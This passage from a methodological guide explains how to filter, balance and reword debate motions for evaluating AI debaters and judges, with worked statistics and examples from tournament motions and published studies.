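**A set filtered using one judge may not be balanced for another.** Suppose side advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and two judges' side advantages have a high correlation of 0.8. Only about 48% of the motions inside the 40–60% band for one judge would also be inside it for the other, compared with 31% of motions picked at random. With a correlation of 0.5, only 36% would be, so filtering would have helped very little for the second judge. Anyone who plans to share a set should filter on several judges' verdicts and require balance for each judge.

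**Screening can remove topics with clear evidence.** Salvi and colleagues excluded the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because debating it takes data and research. Jiang and colleagues removed purely factual topics. Both decisions suit studies of opinion, but researchers can't use the remaining motions to test whether debate helps people recognise strong evidence.

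**Filtering narrows the range of subjects.** A relevance score based on daily life favours schools and transport over foreign policy, and a balance filter can remove whole subjects if one judge consistently favours one side on them. This also makes the ranking less general. Suppose A's lead over B varies between motions with a standard deviation of 0.5 because A's knowledge varies by subject. The standard error for A's lead on motions in general would then be about 0.27 with four balanced motions and 400 debates, and about 0.22 when modelling all ten motions, so the filter would reduce precision even though it appeared to improve it.

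A filter acts on estimates, so some motions pass or fail by luck, and regression to the mean affects both groups. With 40 debates on each of the ten motions, a filter on the observed win rate would keep exactly the right four only about 30% of the time. It would reject a motion with a true side advantage of 0.3 about 30% of the time and keep one with a true side advantage of 1 about 6% of the time. New debates on the motions that passed would catch some of those kept by mistake.

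A filter can also change a set in ways unrelated to its purpose. In 2025, Carro and colleagues dropped the questions on which any model's answer was unstable. They did this to measure beliefs, but they probably also removed many of the most balanced questions.

A motion that the weaker debater keeps winning from both sides is worth removing even if it is perfectly balanced. Perhaps the judge rewards a bad habit on that subject. Balkır and colleagues similarly drop test items on which weaker models score higher than stronger ones. Checking for such motions requires many debaters and an estimate of their skill from the other motions, since two or three upsets can easily be due to chance.

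### Choosing by purpose

For ranking debaters, the best general plan is to swap sides on every motion, fit the model and keep everything except broken motions. An organiser building a set for repeated use can reasonably drop the extreme motions too. In the example, removing only the four motions at 2 and 3 would lose 19% of the information but free 40% of the debates, and using those debates on the remaining six motions would more than make up for the loss. A cut at 40–60% is harder to justify, because it also removes motions that are nearly as informative as the ones it keeps.

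Tests of judges need both balanced and lopsided motions. An analyst testing whether longer speeches sway a judge should use balanced motions, where a small influence can change the verdict. Testing whether the judge can recognise an overwhelming case requires motions on which people who know the subject agree. The analyst should not use the judge's own verdicts to select either set. If the analyst keeps only the motions on which judge X splits its verdicts evenly, X will look impartial whatever its leanings.

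Training on a lopsided motion wastes computing time. Common reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt the same task several times and reward the attempts that do better than the group's average. If every attempt wins or every attempt loses, the model learns nothing. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a lower bound on the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The same quantity measures how much information a debate's result gives about skill. The paper studied reasoning problems, but its result should also apply to a debater who argues one side of a motion several times.

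*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on a hard cut-off in training. First, the estimates go out of date as the model improves. When the researchers trained a small model on mathematics, existing methods' estimates of a problem's failure rate were off by more than 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.17 from chance alone, and the errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps. Many problems the methods had picked as 50:50 were far from it. Second, filtering sped up training more than it improved final accuracy, which was 67.4% with random selection and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the various filters.

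Their alternative is to sample every problem, but to sample those of medium difficulty more often. In one setting of their formula, the chance of picking a problem is proportional to p(1 − p). If motions were sampled this way, one with side advantage 2 would come up 42% as often as a balanced one. The debater would still get some practice at arguing a hard side, and the trainers would keep getting new results to update their estimate of the motion's side advantage.

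Motions used to test whether truth wins should be filtered the least, because a filter on win rates can remove the advantage of arguing for the truth. In the earlier example about Venus, the proposition won 80% of debates on the true version and 40% on the false one. A filter that keeps only motions with a proposition win rate of 40–60% would drop the true version and keep the false one. The correct side's win rate would then fall from 70% to 60% with no change in the judge.

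In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues balanced the judges' starting beliefs so that about half were correct and half were wrong. This keeps prior knowledge from deciding the overall result and doesn't exclude any claim for having strong evidence. The analyst can still screen these claims by asking people whether they already know the answer.

### What to publish

Readers can't check a filter if they see only the motions that passed it. The most useful thing to publish is the full list of candidates, with each motion's ratings or pair counts and the reason for every removal. The dropped motions matter as much as the others because another team with a different judge may want to use them.

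The report should also state the band, when the analyst chose it, and which debaters and judges produced the estimates. If the analyst used weights, the report should give the formula and say whether the analyst estimated the side advantages in it from the same debates used for the final ranking.

Finally, it should repeat the main result under other reasonable choices. For the ten motions, that would take three lines:

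| Motions kept | Number | Estimated skill gap from win rates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition's chance of 40–60% | 4 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Proposition's chance of 25–75% | 6 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| All | 10 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

A reader would see that A comes out ahead each time and that the estimated size of its lead depends on the filter. The model's estimate of 0.50 should be reported with these figures because it uses all ten motions and so doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff.

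## Rewording lopsided motions

If the tests suggest that the wording causes the advantage, the analyst can rewrite the motion instead of dropping it. The wording sets each side's burden, which is what that side must get the judge to accept to win. Suppose the proposition has to establish three claims, and the judge accepts each one 80% of the time, independently. The judge then accepts all three only 51% of the time. Removing one claim from the motion raises the proposition's chance of meeting its burden to 64%.

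### Wording that shifts the burden

The examples in the table come from a list of tournament motions from 2012 onwards, published by HPDU, a Japanese high school debating organisation. The list doesn't include debate results, and nobody seems to have published measurements of these effects in AI debates. The directions of the effects are therefore predictions, based on how arguments work, that still need testing.

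| Wording | Example | Usually favours | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute terms | Ban all forms of gambling | Opposition | Name the main case, such as casinos |
| "More harm than good" | Cram school culture does more harm than good for students | Opposition, slightly | State who is harmed and what the alternative is |
| Strong verb | Ban tobacco | Opposition | Try "limit", then "discourage" |
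| "Can" | Long-distance relationships can be as successful as others | Proposition | Replace "can be" with "are usually" |
| Vague actor or mechanism | Limit migration to cities in developing countries | Whichever side fills the gap | Name the actor and one mechanism |
| Exception or condition | Allow performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision | The side whose opponent loses an argument | Remove the condition |
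| Call for change | Abolish the Olympic Games | Opposition | Name the alternative the opposition must defend |

An absolute term in a motion lets the opposition win with one good counterexample. The opposition might defeat a motion to ban all gambling, for example, by citing a charity raffle. In human debating, the proposition only has to prove such a motion "in the significant majority of cases", according to Stockley's *Defining Motions & Constructing Cases*, a 2002 guide to the World Schools Debating Championships. A model judge may not apply that rule unless its prompt includes it, and the debaters need the same instruction.

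"More harm than good" sets the threshold at the point where harm equals good, so a judge who can't tell which is larger has no reason to accept the motion. It is still easier to defend than a ban, because the proposition doesn't have to show that any policy would work. It also leaves the baseline open, so each side may assume the one that suits it. Social media may do more harm than good compared with no social media at all, or only compared with a better-regulated version.

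A motion's verb helps determine which stock arguments each side can use. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues, 2019) treats a motion as an action plus a topic, such as "ban" plus "smoking". Bilu and colleagues wrote 37 pairs of opposing arguments that recur in many debates, and 87% of their 689 motions fitted at least one pair. One argument is that banning a product creates a black market, where the product is more dangerous. If the verb is "discourage" instead of "ban", the opposition mostly loses that argument. The topic also matters. Bilu and colleagues point out that the black market is a poor argument against banning breastfeeding in public.

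Vague motions usually help the proposition in human debates. Stockley warns that the proposition can choose an unexpected meaning, while the opposition has to prepare for several. This advantage may not hold in a simultaneous AI debate, where neither side has seen the other's opening speech. The opposition can attack the worst version of the policy while the proposition defends the best one. Naming an actor and a mechanism in the motion prevents this mismatch, but every further detail gives the opposition something else to attack.

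A condition in a motion can remove an argument from either side. HPDU's 2022 motion proposed allowing drugs in sport. The 2024 version added "under medical supervision", which removed much of the opposition's health argument. A 2021 motion on whether medical workers should be able to opt out during a pandemic assumed that they had enough protective equipment, which took away one of the proposition's best arguments.

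A motion that calls for change gives the opposition several ways to win. According to Stockley, the opposition can argue that the problem is smaller than the proposition claims, that the change won't solve it, or that something else would solve it better. Any one of these arguments may be enough, so the proposition has to answer all of them.

### What the opposition must still be able to argue

Most of these repairs help the proposition, so it is easy to overcorrect. World Schools rules forbid the proposition to define a motion as something obviously true or true by definition, because the opposition would have nothing to say. In a 1995 semi-final on whether extremism is the catalyst for progress, one team defined extremists as radical groups that contribute to the advancement of society. Its opponents pointed out that this made the motion circular and won unanimously.

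An analyst can check a reworded motion by writing the opposition's case against it. If the motion calls for change, at least one of the three lines of attack should still support a serious argument. If the motion makes a judgement, such as "There is too much money in sport", the opposition should be able to dispute the proposition's standard for "too much", offer a better one or show that sport doesn't meet the standard.

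Stockley's examples also suggest when a condition is fair. A team proposing that gay couples should be allowed to adopt may leave out countries that outlaw homosexuality, because the question can't arise there. A team proposing state subsidies for private schools can't limit the debate to the United States, because other countries have private schools too, and such a limit would only remove examples useful to one side.

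Stating the burden matters because judges don't always agree on what it is. Kobayashi (2021), in *Differences in Adjudication Results in Parliamentary Debate*, examined two Japanese high school finals, one with 19 judges and one with 11. The judges disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what the motion required each side to prove.

### Motions that were hard for the affirmative

In *Exploring the Impartialities of Debate Motions in High School Parliamentary Debate Tournaments in Japan*, Kobayashi (2022) studied 24 motions and 540 rounds from six tournaments. Kobayashi qualitatively examined the motions with a large gap between the two sides' win rates, identified four traits that partly explain why the affirmative found them hard to win, and made five recommendations for choosing motions. The article is in Japanese, and its English abstract doesn't list the traits or recommendations.

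The number of rounds limits what we can conclude from such traits. Motions average 22.5 rounds each, so a win rate has a standard error of about 10.5 percentage points. Even if all 24 motions were balanced, we would expect about one to show a split of roughly 71:29 or worse. The gaps on the selected motions are probably exaggerated too.

A trait shared by the lopsided motions explains little if the balanced ones also have it. To compare them fairly, someone who doesn't know the results could label all 24 motions for each trait. Rewording a motion is a stronger test because it changes the trait but keeps the subject the same.

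### Six motions written to be fair

Prasad and Nguyen adapted the six motions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* from World Schools motions, and describe them as having explicit burdens of proof for both sides. In shortened form, they are:

| Proposal | Alternative named in the motion |
|---|---|
| Make large TV news broadcasters give equal prime-time coverage to parties polling above 10%, and a right of reply within 48 hours | Watchdog guidelines and voluntary codes |
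| Let voters recall US state governors by petition | Impeachment by the state legislature only |
| Put all G20 nations in a single carbon trading market | A separate carbon tax in each nation |
| Cap one person's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15% | Concentrated private control |
| Move governments from running space activities to regulating private ones | None beyond the present role |
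| Have professors engage in public advocacy in their field | None |

Four of the motions use "rather than" or "instead of" to specify what the opposition must defend, but none states what either side has to prove. Naming an alternative should help the proposition, because the opposition can no longer choose its own solution. The recall motion also helps the proposition by ruling out removal in a governor's first and last six months, which answers the objection that petitions would disrupt a new term. The phrase "concentrated private control" helps the proposition as well, because it is an unflattering name for the opposition's position.

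But all six motions would require someone to do something new or do more of what they already do, so the opposition could still argue that the problem was minor or the plan wouldn't work. The added details also gave the opposition more to attack, since the broadcasting motion alone contains two thresholds and a deadline. The judges were instructed in their prompt to hold both sides to the same standard of proof, but that doesn't help a side that has more claims to prove.

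The opposition still won 71.7% of the debates, so careful wording doesn't guarantee balance. The rewording may still have helped, but the paper reports no debates on the original World Schools motions for comparison. If the opposition would have won 85% of those, for example, the rewording helped a great deal.

### Rewriting one motion and testing it again

A short example is the motion that professors should "actively engage in public advocacy" on social and political issues in their field. Prasad and Nguyen don't give results for each motion, so the numbers below are illustrative.

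The analyst first lists what each side has to show. In a motion about professors and advocacy, "should actively engage" sounds like a duty for every professor. On that reading, the proposition has to show that advocacy does good, that professors in general ought to do it, and that the benefit outweighs any loss of public trust in research. The opposition can win by describing a professor who serves the public better by staying in the laboratory. The motion also leaves open who would act on it.

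Two alternatives reduce the burden by different amounts:

- **Encourage:** "Universities should encourage professors to engage in public advocacy on political issues in their field."
- **Free:** "Professors should be free to engage in public advocacy on political issues in their field."

Rewording a motion with "encourage" changes both who acts and how strong the demand is. That is fine for repairing the motion, but an analyst who wants to know which change mattered would need a version that makes only one of them.

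The original has to run again alongside the alternatives, so that the rewrite doesn't get credit for regression to the mean. The same debaters argue all three versions before the same judges, with speaking order balanced and the number of debates fixed in advance. Suppose each version gets 80 swapped pairs:

| Version | Proposition won both | Opposition won both | Each side won once | Side advantage | Proposition's share between equals (90% interval) |
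|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 34 | 39 | −0.79 | 31% (24–39%) |
| Encourage | 17 | 20 | 43 | −0.08 | 48% (41–55%) |
| Free | 36 | 8 | 36 | 0.75 | 68% (61–75%) |

With a tolerance band of 40–60%, the original is lopsided, "encourage" is balanced and "free" is lopsided in the other direction. The analyst should also test the change itself, because two intervals on different sides of a limit don't prove that the versions differ. From the original to "encourage", the side advantage rises by 0.71. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the two squared standard errors added together:

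√(0.21² + 0.17²) = 0.27

The 95% interval for the change runs from about 0.2 to 1.2, so the new wording almost certainly helped, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. These figures assume independent pairs. An analyst who resamples whole pairings instead should keep each pairing's debates on all three versions together.

Testing the three versions takes 480 debates, which would cost about $50 at the prices assumed earlier. Smaller improvements take many more debates to detect. Showing that a rewrite moved the proposition's share from 40% to 50% would take about 390 independent debates on each version for 80% power.

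### How a rewrite can go wrong

Rewording can change the question being debated. "Free" replaces a duty with a permission, so its debates are about academic freedom. Whether advocacy damages trust in research was central to the original motion, but such damage is a weak reason to forbid professors to speak. To check for this kind of change, the analyst can list the main arguments from the original debates and ask people who haven't seen the results which arguments still apply to the new version. If 12 of 15 still apply to "encourage" but only 5 apply to "free", "free" is a new motion and should be listed separately in the set. The argument pairs compiled by Bilu and colleagues could serve as the list for many topics.

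**A rewording can overshoot.** The figures for "free" show this clearly with 80 pairs. With only 20, the interval would run from about 53% to 80%, overlapping the 40–60% band, so the version would count as undecided and the analyst couldn't yet tell that it had overshot. When one version favours the opposition and another favours the proposition, the obvious next step is to try a wording of intermediate strength.

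If an analyst keeps rewording a motion, one version will eventually look balanced by luck. Suppose the analyst tests five rewrites on 20 swapped pairs each, and all five have a true side advantage of 0.5. With equally skilled debaters, there is about a 30% chance that at least one estimate will fall within 0.1 of zero. The chosen version therefore needs to be tested on new debates, just as a flagged motion does.

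**A rewrite can suit one judge.** A judge may be biased against the word "advocacy" or toward anything that "encourages". The analyst should keep at least one judge out of the rewriting and have it read the debates on both versions of the motion. If this judge's estimates are −0.68 for the original and −0.60 for the "encourage" version, the rewrite improved the balance by only 0.08 for the new judge, compared with 0.71 for the first panel.

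The gap between the two improvements is 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.38 if the verdicts are independent. The standard error is probably smaller, since everyone read the same debates. This uncertainty is a reason to add judges before attributing the gap to the panel's taste. The added judges should be different models from one another, unlike Prasad and Nguyen's jury of six, which had two copies each of three models. If they also see little improvement, the analyst can keep "encourage" for contests that the first panel will decide and label it as untested or lopsided for everyone else.
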